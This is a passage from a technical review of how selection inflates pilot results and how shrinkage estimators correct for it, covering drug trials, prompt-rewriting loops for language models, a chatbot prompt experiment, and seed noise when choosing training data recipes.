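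discounted effect = observed effect − (standard error)²/(average true effect of past drugs)

With 50 patients per arm, the standard error in this model is 0.6, so the discount is 0.36 and an observed effect of 1.79 becomes 1.43. That removes nearly 80% of the average inflation in the table, even though those drugs came from a log-normal prior. The formula fails for results near zero by making them negative, but a company would rarely take such a drug further. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* considers trials that measure survival, where the variance of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about four divided by the number of events. Under the same rule, doubling the number of events would halve the discount.

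A badly chosen prior can distort the estimates. If the true effects are log-normal but the company assumes the mixture, it will raise some modest results instead of lowering them, because under the mixture a drug that works at all probably has an effect near 2. It will also lower the highest results too much. But with only 20 patients per arm, either wrong prior was much better than no discount.

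To see which prior is realistic, Wiklund and Burman collected 1,077 industry-sponsored phase 2 trials from the ClinicalTrials.gov registry and estimated each trial's effect from its p-value and sample size. The log-normal and exponential priors fitted the results reasonably well, and the mixture fitted less well. The patterns were similar across seven disease areas. In most trials, the observed effect was smaller than the planners had apparently expected.

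These data are weaker than one would expect from the number of trials. The p-values did not show whether a drug had helped or harmed, so every effect counted as positive. Many trials in the registry reported no p-value, and Wiklund and Burman had to leave out those that gave only a range, such as "p > 0.05". Both problems probably make past drugs look better than they were, so a prior based on these data would discount new results too little. A developer with complete records of earlier pilots would have a better basis for a prior.

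Wiklund and Burman also work through an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers tested many existing drugs against the disease. They assume 200 drugs, three quarters of which have no effect on a death rate of 20%, and phase 2 trials with 50 patients per arm. About 18% of the effective drugs and 6% of the ineffective ones pass, which is nine drugs of each kind. Selection raises the share of effective drugs from a quarter to a half, but it also discards more than 40 drugs that work. Among the drugs that pass, phase 2 overstates the reduction in the death rate by 6.1 percentage points on average. Discounting would correct that estimate, but only larger trials or a lower threshold would let more of the effective drugs pass.

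### What reviewers and regulators recommend

In their 2022 review, Robertson and colleagues surveyed 145 papers on estimation after adaptive trials, which can change course partway through. For trials that select among several arms, they report that shrinkage can be the most effective way to reduce mean squared error. They do not name a best estimator overall, and the simulations do not support choosing one, because the only unbiased estimators have a higher mean squared error than shrinkage in most cases, and shrinkage is biased in a direction that depends on the unknown true effects.

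In their 2023 companion review, Robertson and colleagues recommend choosing the estimator while planning the trial, after simulating its bias and variance over a range of plausible effects. If an unbiased or bias-reduced estimate is available, they prefer it to the naive one and would report both. They suggest that precision may matter more than unbiasedness in a phase 2 trial that will guide a later study, whereas an unbiased estimate is essential in a definitive phase 3 trial. For a trial that keeps only the best arm, they favor judging bias only among the trials in which that arm won, as Cohen and Sackrowitz do.

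They also want the trial's analysis plan to name one adjusted estimate as the primary one, so that nobody can pick the most flattering figure afterward. Their example is a trial of a cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis, which narrowly missed stopping early for a strong result. The naive estimate was that 13.7 percentage points more patients got relief with the extract than with the placebo. Estimates that average over all the ways the trial might have gone were between 12.8 and 13.4 points. Estimates that account for the trial having continued were higher, between 17.2 and 19.1 points, because a trial that continues has probably had an unluckily low interim result. In simulations of the same design, the average estimates were much closer together, so the choice of estimator can matter much more in a single trial than it does on average.

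In its 2019 guidance, quoted in the 2023 review, the FDA asks companies to plan "methods for adjusting estimates to reduce or remove bias" and to use them where they exist. Companies that report a naive estimate should evaluate its likely bias and present it with caution. The draft E20 guideline calls for little or no bias in confirmatory trials, which would favor the Cohen–Sackrowitz estimate over shrinkage. The CONSORT extension for adaptive trials, an international reporting standard, is less strict. Under it, researchers should state when they have used naive estimates and discuss the possible bias.

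Few trials follow this advice. Robertson and colleagues found 22 multi-arm trials with treatment selection or early stopping that had reported results by May 2022, and only two gave an adjusted estimate. They attribute this to a widespread belief that the bias is negligible and to a shortage of software. Another obstacle is that nobody knows how to construct a valid confidence interval for many adjusted estimates. The usual interval around the naive estimate may be the only one available, but in Bowden and Glimm's simulations with equally good treatments, it contained the true value less often as the number of arms grew.

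## What shrinkage did when tested on language models

Statisticians mostly test shrinkage in simulations where they set the true effects, because nobody can look up the true effect of a real drug. With language models, a researcher can test it more directly by shrinking the winner's score using only the selection set, then comparing the result with the winner's score on hundreds of fresh items. Hu and Tang did this with models that rewrite their own instructions. Theirs is the most direct test of shrinkage on AI pilots so far, but it covers prompts for small language models, not training runs.

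### Twenty rounds of rewriting

The main experiments used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77), and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In every round, the model received the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. Under *greedy acceptance*, the new version with the best score on the selection set replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. Each run lasted 20 rounds and used the same 16, 64 or 256 items throughout.

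In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every version on the 600 fresh items to estimate its true gain over the current instruction, with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points. On TREC, most first-round versions were real improvements. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and the task. The average later version was between 0.2 and 13.5 points worse, and a few were far worse than that.

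### One error that all four versions share

As with any shared baseline, a current instruction that scores low by chance makes all four measured gains too high by the same amount. Hu and Tang therefore split the noise in two:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + individual error

The true gains in a round come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the individual errors have standard deviation σ. (Hu and Tang write s for τ and e_η for σ.) A version's expected true lead over the average of its round is its measured lead multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²), the usual shrinkage fraction. The shared error cancels because it shifts the version's measured gain and the round's average equally.

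A loop can estimate both σ² and τ² from its own item-by-item logs. For σ², it takes the difference between two versions' results on each item, then divides the variance of those differences by twice the number of items. For τ², it subtracts σ² from the variance of the measured gains within a round.

Suppose the four versions are tested on 16 items and, compared with the current instruction, get two more answers right, one more, the same number, and one fewer. Their measured gains are 12.5, 6.25, 0 and −6.25 points, with a mean of 3.1 and a variance of 65. If half the per-item variance is 0.05, σ² is 31 in squared points. Subtracting that from 65 gives a τ² of 34 and a shrinkage fraction of 34/65, or 0.52. Shrinkage then reduces the winner's lead over the mean from 9.4 points to 4.9, and its estimated gain from 12.5 to 8.0.

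In these experiments, the shared error was about as large as the individual error, so it would be about 5.6 points here. If the current instruction scored 5.6 points too low, the estimate of 8.0 would include all of that error.

Testing every candidate on the same items is still a good idea. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared eight configurations of a 7-billion-parameter model, which differed in sampling temperature, worked examples and whether the model reasoned step by step. When all eight shared 64 items from the MMLU-Pro test, the winner's score was 3.5 points too high on average. When each had eight items of its own, for the same total of 64, the winner's score was 21.4 points too high. Much of the difference arises because sharing lets each configuration be tested on eight times as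 many items.

Viakhirev and colleagues also tested how well a normal model with the measured covariances predicts the winner's score. With 64 shared items, its average error was about 0.1 points or less on each of four benchmarks. A normal model can therefore work well for a fixed list of configurations, but rewritten instructions are a harder case because they occasionally fail disastrously.

### Shrinking the winner's lead

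Hu and Tang first tested the shrinkage fraction on the runs in which they had scored every version on the fresh set. They drew small subsets of each run's 256 selection items, estimated the fraction from that run's rounds up to that point, and compared the winner's shrunken lead with its lead on the fresh set. With 16 items, the winners' measured leads were 5.0 points too high on average. After shrinkage, the average lead was within 0.6 points of the average on the fresh set.

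The amount of shrinkage needed varied widely by model and task. With 16 items, the winner's true lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. The loops' own estimates of this percentage were off by 10 percentage points on average across settings. A single run's estimate is less reliable, with a standard deviation of 12 to 21 points at 16 items. In the example above, changing the percentage by 20 points would move the winner's estimated gain by 1.9 points.

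A single disastrous version raises the estimate of τ, as the failed training run did among the data recipes, so the normal formula shrinks too little. When Hu and Tang used the actual distribution of true gains instead of a normal one, the average error in the predicted fraction fell from 0.064 to 0.034. But in an ordinary loop that distribution is unknown, because there is no large fresh set on which to measure every version.

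This test was also fairly easy. The instructions came from loops that had selected on 256 items, so the current instruction's own score was only slightly inflated in each round.

### Shrinking the gain of a whole run

At the end of a run, a developer usually wants to know how much better the final instruction is than the first. Hu and Tang compared several estimates of that gain with the gain on fresh items. The naive estimate uses the scores on the selection set. The shrunken estimate adds up the accepted changes after shrinking each one's lead over its round's average. For an *audit*, they scored only the first and current instructions on items the loop never used for selection. Each table cell gives the bias, then the root-mean-square error, in points.

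| Estimate of the run's gain | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +10.8, 15.5 | +6.1, 9.0 | +1.8, 4.7 |
| Shrinkage | +0.7, 10.7 | −0.7, 7.6 | −1.4, 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 unused items | 0.0, 10.7 | −0.3, 11.9 | +0.1, 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 unused items | 0.0, 5.7 | −0.1, 6.3 | 0.0, 6.7 |

The first two columns each cover 151 runs and the last covers 55. With 16 items, the average true gain was 6.2 points and the average naive estimate was about 17. Shrinkage removed nearly all of this overstatement without further evaluations.

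That average combines errors in opposite directions. For individual combinations of model and task, the shrunken estimate for greedy loops with 16 items ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. Shrinkage removed too much on TREC, where the early gains were large and real, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K, because much of the overstatement there was in the shared error. A developer working on only one of these tasks would not benefit from the errors cancelling out.

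Shrinkage also barely improved the precision of a single report. With 16 items, the root-mean-square error fell from 15.5 to 10.7 points, but almost all of that drop came from removing the average bias. The scatter around the bias fell only from about 11 points to 10.7. With 256 items, where the naive bias was already small, shrinkage made the total error slightly worse.

For loops that selected on 16 items, shrinkage was as accurate as an audit on 16 unused items, so it saved 32 evaluations. An audit of these loops on 64 unused items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 used for selection. It cut the root-mean-square error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still about as large as the average gain. For loops that selected on 256 items, the 64-item audit had a larger total error than the naive estimate because its noise outweighed the bias it removed.

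### Inflation that builds up over the rounds

The fresh-set formula assumes that the shared error averages zero, which is true in the first round, before the loop has used the items to choose anything. Once the loop accepts a version that scored well by luck, that version becomes the baseline, and the baseline's score is then inflated. In the main study, Hu and Tang planned 336 runs and wrote down their hypotheses before starting. The table shows the average inflation in the current instruction's score in the greedy runs, after subtracting the first instruction's luck on the same items.

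| Selection items | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 points | 11.8 points | 13.6 points |
| 64 | 3.6 points | 5.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 0.0 points | 0.7 points | 1.7 points |

Shrinkage toward the average of a round cannot detect this inflation, since all the versions compete with the same inflated baseline.

Each accepted change adds exactly its own overstatement to the inflation. For changes accepted in the first round, Hu and Tang predicted this overstatement from the noise and a prior they had estimated in separate pilot runs. With 16 items, the prediction was 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1. The predictions were less accurate for individual combinations of model and task. On TREC with the smaller model, the prediction was 5.9 and the observed average was 1.9. On Banking77, the prediction was 7.0 and the observed average was 12.9.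 Each of these two averages covers only four to six changes, however.

Changes accepted later, against an instruction the loop had already selected, added 5.2 points each with 16 items, about half of what the fresh-set model implies. One possible explanation, which Hu and Tang call *lock-in*, is that the current instruction's luck makes it harder for challengers to beat. This is the protective effect that Chen and Li described, but Hu and Tang did not isolate it from other causes.

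Lock-in might even be useful when most proposals are harmful. In a small exploratory comparison on TREC, the loop accepted 33 changes over three runs when it drew 64 new items for every round, compared with 16 when it reused the same items. Its final instructions gained 14.4 points with new items and 21.3 with reused ones. New items remove the accumulated luck from each comparison, but they also give a bad rewrite another chance to score well by luck.

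The accumulated error can make a stalled loop appear to be improving. Hu and Tang restarted a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that was already good. With 16 items, the average apparent gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the apparent gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the true gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

### Correcting an estimate versus improving a decision

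Within a round, shrinkage does not change which version comes first. It can change whether the loop should accept that version at all. If X_k is the measured gain of version k, X̄ the average over the K versions in the round, and σ_c the standard deviation of the shared error, the expected true gain is

μ + (X_k − X̄) × τ²/(τ² + σ²) + (X̄ − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ² + Kσ_c²)

The last term also shrinks the round's average toward μ, so this estimate does correct for the shared error. But the developer has to know the typical effect of a rewrite. Hu and Tang took μ and τ from pilot runs in which they had scored every version on a large set of items. For later rounds on TREC with the smaller model, μ was −9.4 points and τ was 7.1. With those values and the error sizes from the earlier example, the winner that measured 12.5 points better has an expected true gain of −0.6 points, so a rule that accepts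 only positive expected gains would reject it.

This Bayes rule beat greedy acceptance when Hu and Tang replayed single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, greedy decisions lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while Bayes decisions raised it by 0.28. Nearly all of the advantage came from accepting fewer changes. Greedy acceptance made a change in 44% of decisions and the Bayes rule in 8%, but about 59% of accepted changes were harmful under either rule. With 128 items, the advantage shrank to less than 0.1 points.

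The advantage disappeared over whole runs. In the main study, loops using the Bayes rule with 16 items ended 2.1 points below greedy loops on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. On GSM8K they ended 5.7 points below, possibly in part because the prior for that task came from a single pilot run.

Two other cautious rules did no better. The first chose a version on half the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, a difference that could be chance. The second, a standard significance test, was so strict with 16 items that it accepted only three changes in 16 runs on TREC, and it lost 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

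A rule that makes the best single decision may not produce the best sequence of decisions in a real loop. Hu and Tang suggest that lock-in already makes greedy acceptance more cautious there than in a replay with fresh items. Rejecting a good rewrite may also do more harm in a loop, because later rounds cannot build on it.

Evidence is mixed on how much harm greedy acceptance does. *PACE* (2026) found that greedy loops made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false improvements. Its smallest model, with half a billion parameters, lost 4.9 points of true accuracy. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss on Banking77 in their exploratory runs, but in their main study the loss was 0.6 points, well within the noise.

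Estimating the prior inside the loop was riskier than taking it from a pilot. In one development run, the gain peaked at 18.4 points and then fell to 5.8. The estimate of τ had dropped to zero after two rounds, so the rule ignored the measured differences between versions and relied on the estimate of μ, which was still positive from the early rounds. It therefore accepted versions that had scored worse than the current instruction. Hu and Tang then also required the measured gain to be positive.

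A pilot on one model helped with decisions for another model on the same task. A pilot on a different task still prevented the losses from greedy acceptance, but the resulting rule was no better than a standard significance test. So when a developer reuses a prior, matching the task probably matters more than matching the model.

Using more selection items was the only change that clearly improved whole runs, and it did so on TREC but not on GSM8K. On TREC, going from 16 items to 256 raised the true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one, but took sixteen times as much evaluation.

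### Two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang also measured the overstatement in two published tools, GEPA and MIPROv2, using Qwen3.5-4B to do the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model to write the instructions. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the instruction based on failures, then returns the candidate that scores best on a selection set it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions at the start and then searches among them. The last column gives the overstatement that the inflation formula predicts.

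| Optimizer and task | Selection items | Reported gain | True gain | Predicted overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 14.1 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 7.7 |
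| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

For GEPA with 16 items, the actual overstatement was 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, well above the predictions. GEPA builds new candidates from those that did well on the selection set, so the scores of its whole pool are inflated before it picks a winner. For MIPROv2, whose candidate list is fixed, the formula's predictions were closer, although it predicted too large an overstatement on TREC with 16 items, where many candidates tied.

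The small set did not always lead to a worse choice. With the same evaluation budget, GEPA could try 91 candidates on 16 items but only 9 on 256, and its true gains, measured on the separate 600 items, were about equal. MIPROv2 searched nearly the same list of candidates with both sets, and on TREC the larger set roughly doubled its true gain. The GEPA paper also reports results on separate test sets, so the overstatement here applies to the optimizer's internal scores and not to its published results.

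### Shrinkage in a live chatbot

In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) also applied shrinkage to selected prompts, in this case for Ash, a commercial mental-health chatbot. They improved its prompt over eight cycles, each time testing one to three new prompts against the current one on randomly assigned users for about 48 hours. They kept the prompt that most increased the share of users who returned the next day, provided it passed safety checks. Multiplying the winners' measured gains together gives a total improvement of 29.4%.

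To correct this, Zhu and colleagues pooled all 19 new prompts from the eight cycles. The average measured gain had a standard error of 3.05%, while the estimated spread of the true gains was 1.88%, so most of the variation was noise. Shrinkage lowered the estimated gain of the last cycle's winner from 6.5% to 2.5%, and the estimated total gain from 29.4% to 13.2% (95% interval, 4.4% to 22.7%).

The design avoids two of the problems in Hu and Tang's loops. Each cycle measured the current prompt again on newly assigned users, so luck in earlier measurements did not carry over. Zhu and colleagues shrank toward an average over all the cycles, so the correction also reduced errors from a single cycle's control group.

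But there was no fresh data to check the 13.2% against. Zhu and colleagues also simulated the selection process and got 11.1%, but they drew the simulation's true effects from the same fitted prior. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period. They do not count this as confirmation, because the app was also changing in other ways.

About two fifths of the corrected total comes from the group average toward which the gains are shrunk. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the average new prompt raises retention by 1.02%, and shrinkage adds most of that amount to the estimate for each of the seven winners, whatever its own result. With only 19 prompts, the standard error of this average is roughly 0.8%. If the true average were zero, the same calculation would give a total of about 7.6%. The published interval leaves out this uncertainty because it treats the prior as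 known. The 29.4% surely needed to be lowered, but the data are too limited to determine very precisely by how much.

### Evidence from training runs

No published study appears to have tested shrinkage on training configurations, although several have found the same selection problem there. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, trained a small model before and after a change that only renamed a variable. A rule that kept any change with a better score accepted this one 8 times out of 20, purely because of noise between runs.

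AI agents that run training experiments seem to make similar mistakes. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 logged experiments in which agents tried to train a small language model faster. Of the results that agents read as improvements, only 16% had truly beaten the best result so far, but 91% became the basis for later experiments. Noise probably explains only part of this, since agents can also misread their results.

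Existing remedies are rules for accepting changes and do not correct the size of the gain. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes agents that search for better training recipes. The agents accept a change at once if its gain is more than twice the standard deviation between repeated runs. For smaller gains, they train again with a new random seed and accept the change only if both runs beat the current best.

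*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on training configurations. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a conventional machine-learning classifier, for 200 rounds, and the loop reused one evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Under the competing rules, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. A strict test, with feedback to the model limited to whether a change was accepted, reduced this to zero, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best competing rule's. Caution did much less harm here than in Hu and Tang's loops, probably because a small gain can be confirmed with thousands of examples but not with 16.

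A test of shrinkage on training recipes would also need a different estimate of σ. Hu and Tang could estimate σ from item-by-item results because their candidates were instructions for a fixed model. The item results of a single training run don't show how much the score varies with the random seed, so a developer who used only these results would underestimate σ and shrink the winner's score too little.

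## From a pilot result to the full training run

A developer who reports that a data recipe scores 74.5% may mean the score of the one model they tested, the average score they would get if they trained many models with the recipe, or the score they forecast for a much larger model they have not trained yet. The right amount of shrinkage is different in each case.

### What the score describes

A *checkpoint* is the saved model from one training run. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, define a *recipe* as everything that determines the outcome of training except the random draw, so a checkpoint is one sample from its recipe. The random draw comes from a *seed*, a number that typically fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. Training again with a new seed gives a different checkpoint with a different true score.

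Suppose the developer trains a recipe with r seeds and tests every checkpoint on the same n questions. Let v be the variance of a single question's result and s the standard deviation of the checkpoints' true scores across seeds.

| What the developer wants to know | Variance of the error, σ² |
|---|---|
| The true score of one checkpoint | v/n |
| The recipe's average score at the pilot's size | v/n + s²/r |
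| The recipe's score at full scale | v/n + s²/r, plus the error in predicting one size from another |

(The item term in the second row also falls a little with more seeds, because checkpoints from different seeds miss different questions.)

The seed term can matter more than the item term. When the eight recipes that scored between 64.5% and 74.5% all answer the same 400 questions, the item variance specific to each recipe is only 1.25, and Lindley's estimator lowers the winner's score from 74.5 to 74.1. If s is 2 points and the developer trained each recipe once, the seeds add 4 to the variance. The total of 5.25 is the same as when each recipe had its own 400 questions, so the winner's estimate is again 72.7. A developer who ignored the seeds would subtract 0.4 points from the winner's score instead of 1.8.

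The estimate of 74.1 is still the right one for a developer who plans to release that particular checkpoint. But a full training run starts from a new seed, so a developer deciding whether to pay for one needs the estimate of 72.7. Testing the winning checkpoint on fresh questions would not reveal the difference, because its score would still benefit from the same lucky seed.

Adding questions would not help much here either. Tripling them to 1,200 would lower σ from 2.3 to 2.1 points, whereas training each recipe with three seeds would lower it to 1.6.

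### How large seed noise is

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building five more training corpora because accuracy was not rising. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and every difference between corpora and training schedules they had been trying to explain was smaller than that range. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but this estimate from three runs is very rough, and the one low-scoring run accounts for nearly all of it.

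To have a 90% chance of detecting a true gain of Δ at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about 21 × (s/Δ)² seeds for each recipe, where s is the standard deviation across seeds. With s at 4.4 points, detecting a 3.2-point gain would take about 40 seeds per recipe. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the seed standard deviation in reinforcement-learning post-training at about 5 points and estimates that detecting a 2-point gain takes roughly 99 seeds per configuration. Hardly anyone can afford that many runs, and a pilot with one run per recipe falls far short.

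However, seed noise is often much smaller, and it seems to fall as training runs get larger. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) fine-tuned a small classifier and scored it on 1,065 items, which gives an item error of 1.0 point. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.6 points with a fifth of the training data and 0.1 with all of it. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the average over a suite of benchmarks varied between training seeds by 0.4 to 0.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters and by less than 0.1 at 3.3 billion. If this pattern is general, a pilot has more seed noise than the full run it is meant to predict.

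A score on a single benchmark can be noisier than an average over many. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied widely across eight seeds, and still varied substantially when every model saw the data in the same order. A few runs may still be enough to detect a large effect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a short phase of training on synthetic data before ordinary pretraining. At 3 billion parameters, the effect on each category of downstream task had the same sign with all three seeds, while the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

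Repeated runs measure only the randomness that the developer lets vary. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, changing the training seed hardly affected the score at 3.3 billion parameters, but drawing a new random sample of training documents moved it by about 0.45 points. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) analyzes 125 BERT models that differ in both their pretraining and their fine-tuning seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 38% of the variance on two tasks and 13% on a third, which a developer would miss by repeatedly fine-tuning a single pretrained checkpoint.

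Most of the noise can also come from sampling answers rather than from differences between seeds. In *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), models answered each problem four times, and randomness in those answers accounted for about 86% of the variance between runs. Sampling more answers per problem would have removed most of the noise with little extra compute. A developer therefore has to measure both sources of variance before deciding whether to run more seeds or sample more answers.

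Some recipes occasionally fail outright, so a normal distribution describes their scores poorly. Choi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, to detect made-up answers. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several of those scored close to chance. The recipe's mean lies between these two groups, where there are almost no runs. Such a recipe can easily win a pilot that trains each candidate once, because it looks excellent about four times in five. Shrinkage would lower its score by a few points but would not show that the next run might fail.

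Readers outside the company can rarely check any of this. Choi and colleagues examined the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The documentation included results from more than one training run for only three of the models, and a failure rate for none of the 300.

### Twenty-five data recipes at fourteen sizes

For *DataDecide*, released in April 2025, Magnusson and colleagues trained every recipe at every size with three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. They averaged each recipe's three 1-billion-parameter models to get its full-scale result. The 150-million-parameter models ranked about 80% of recipe pairs correctly, using roughly 2% of the compute needed for the 1-billion-parameter models.

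Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points for some recipes. The "right" order therefore also depends partly on chance, and some of the 20% may be pairs too close to rank reliably.

Magnusson and colleagues use two quantities to explain why small models rank the recipes well on some benchmarks and poorly on others. *Noise* is the standard deviation between seeds, averaged over the recipes, and *spread* is the standard deviation of the recipes' mean scores. Noise is the seed part of σ. Spread is roughly τ, but slightly larger, because an average of three runs still contains a third of the seed variance. Small models ranked the recipes well on MMLU because the noise was low, and on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, because the spread was wide. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the ranking was barely better than chance at any smaller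 size.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used the DataDecide models to compare benchmarks. The ratio of the spread of a benchmark's scores to their noise predicted how often small models would order the recipes correctly, with a correlation of 0.79. Neither spread nor noise alone was a good predictor. This result fits the shrinkage formula, in which the fraction kept depends only on τ/σ.

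A developer can sometimes improve the ratio without more training. Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of by the share of answers they got right. On two coding tests that were too hard for small models, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from about chance to 80%.

Heineman and colleagues measured noise by how much a benchmark score varies over the last few checkpoints of one run, which takes almost no extra compute. In 20 repeated runs at 1 billion parameters, benchmarks with more checkpoint variation also varied more between seeds. *What Broke & Why* warns against treating checkpoint variation as seed variation. This is compatible with Heineman's result, because checkpoint variation can show which benchmarks are noisy without giving the value of s that shrinkage needs.

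Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight scaling-law methods, which fit a curve to each recipe's results at several sizes and extend it to the target size. In principle, these curves can predict that one recipe will overtake another, which a ranking at a single size cannot. But none of the eight methods led to better decisions than the single-size ranking did for the same compute. One likely reason is that each curve is fit to only a few points, so noise in the small runs distorts the fit and extrapolation magnifies the error.

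If pilot and full-scale scores are jointly normal, an 80% success rate implies that a winner should keep about 81% of its lead, measured in standard deviations. The chance that a pilot puts a pair in the right order is then 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores, so 80% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.81. The best of 25 recipes in a pilot is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the group mean, and at full scale it should be about 1.6 standard deviations above.

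The success rate is a poor guide to the worst case, though. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, points out that a ranking of the 25 recipes could put the worst one first and still have 92% of the pairs right, because only 24 of the 300 pairs would be wrong. Training on that recipe would lose 7.6 points at 1 billion parameters. The actual results were less extreme, but the recipe that won at a smaller size was within one point of the best at only 4 of the 13 sizes.

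### When a training setting decides the ranking

DataDecide used the same training settings for every recipe of a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this common practice is a mistake, because a developer tunes the settings of the full run to the chosen data. A comparison at fixed settings may favor a different recipe from the one that would perform best once each recipe's settings were tuned.

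They found that the *learning rate*, the size of each update to the model's weights, mattered most. In one test they trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset called DCLM and on a version with more of the repetitive text removed. DCLM gave the better model at one ordinary learning rate, but at a slightly higher rate the other version gave a better model on both the validation loss (the error in predicting held-out text) and the downstream benchmarks.

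A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, the step lowers the validation loss by approximately

ηA − η²B/2

where A measures how closely the direction of the update matches the direction that would most reduce the validation loss, and B depends on how sharply the loss curves. Suppose A and B are 1 and 4 for one dataset and 0.8 and 2 for another. The first dataset is better when η is below 0.2, and the second is better above it. At a very small η, the B term hardly matters.

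Wang and colleagues therefore propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 data recipes, comparing the small models with separately tuned larger ones. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at the usual learning rates, but at the reduced rates it was above 0.92 for all three families of small model. They also prove that a simplified type of network preserves the order of two datasets if it is wide enough and the learning rate is small enough.

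The remedy looks good for ranking, but it was tested only on targets with at most 1 billion parameters. A model trained so gently has also learned little, so the gap between two such models does not estimate the gain at full scale. Tuning each small model separately is an alternative, but it takes more compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that results scaled predictably from very small models only when the models were fully tuned, and that small models were harder to tune than large ones.

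### A gap that shrinkage leaves alone

Wang and colleagues' reversal comes from the pilot's learning rate, not from sampling luck. A developer who trained hundreds of seeds at the wrong learning rate would get a more precise estimate but still the wrong answer. The amount of shrinkage depends on σ, so with unlimited questions and seeds, shrinkage would leave the pilot score unchanged.

The same goes for gains that decrease as models get larger. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) tested smaller starting weights, which lowered the validation loss by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Repeating the small run, however many times, would not have predicted this decline. Two features of the architecture caused it, and removing them restored the gain. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026)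 describes a similar decline in the advantage of better training algorithms, possibly to zero in large models.

Small runs predict some things very well. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. But they find many failures when predictions have to hold across different recipes, which is what choosing a recipe requires. They also stress that small runs alone cannot show whether their results carry over to larger models, so someone has to train larger models to check.

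### Fitting a line to past runs

A developer who has trained larger models before can use them to estimate the gap. The simplest model is a straight line:

full-scale gain = a + b × pilot gain + error

Here b is the share of a pilot gain that carries over to full scale, and a is the full-scale gain to expect from a change that had no effect in the pilot. The formula uses the true pilot gain, so the developer should shrink the observed gain first.

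Suppose the winner scored 74.5% in the pilot and the baseline's true pilot score is 70%. The observed gain is 4.5 points, which shrinks to 2.7 after accounting for seed noise. If earlier runs suggest that a is zero and b is 0.5, the forecast gain for the full run is 1.4 points. The shrunken gain is uncertain by about 1.8 points, and multiplying by b reduces that to 0.9. If full-scale results also scatter around the line by 1 point, the forecast has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The new recipe then has roughly a one in six chance of doing worse than the baseline.

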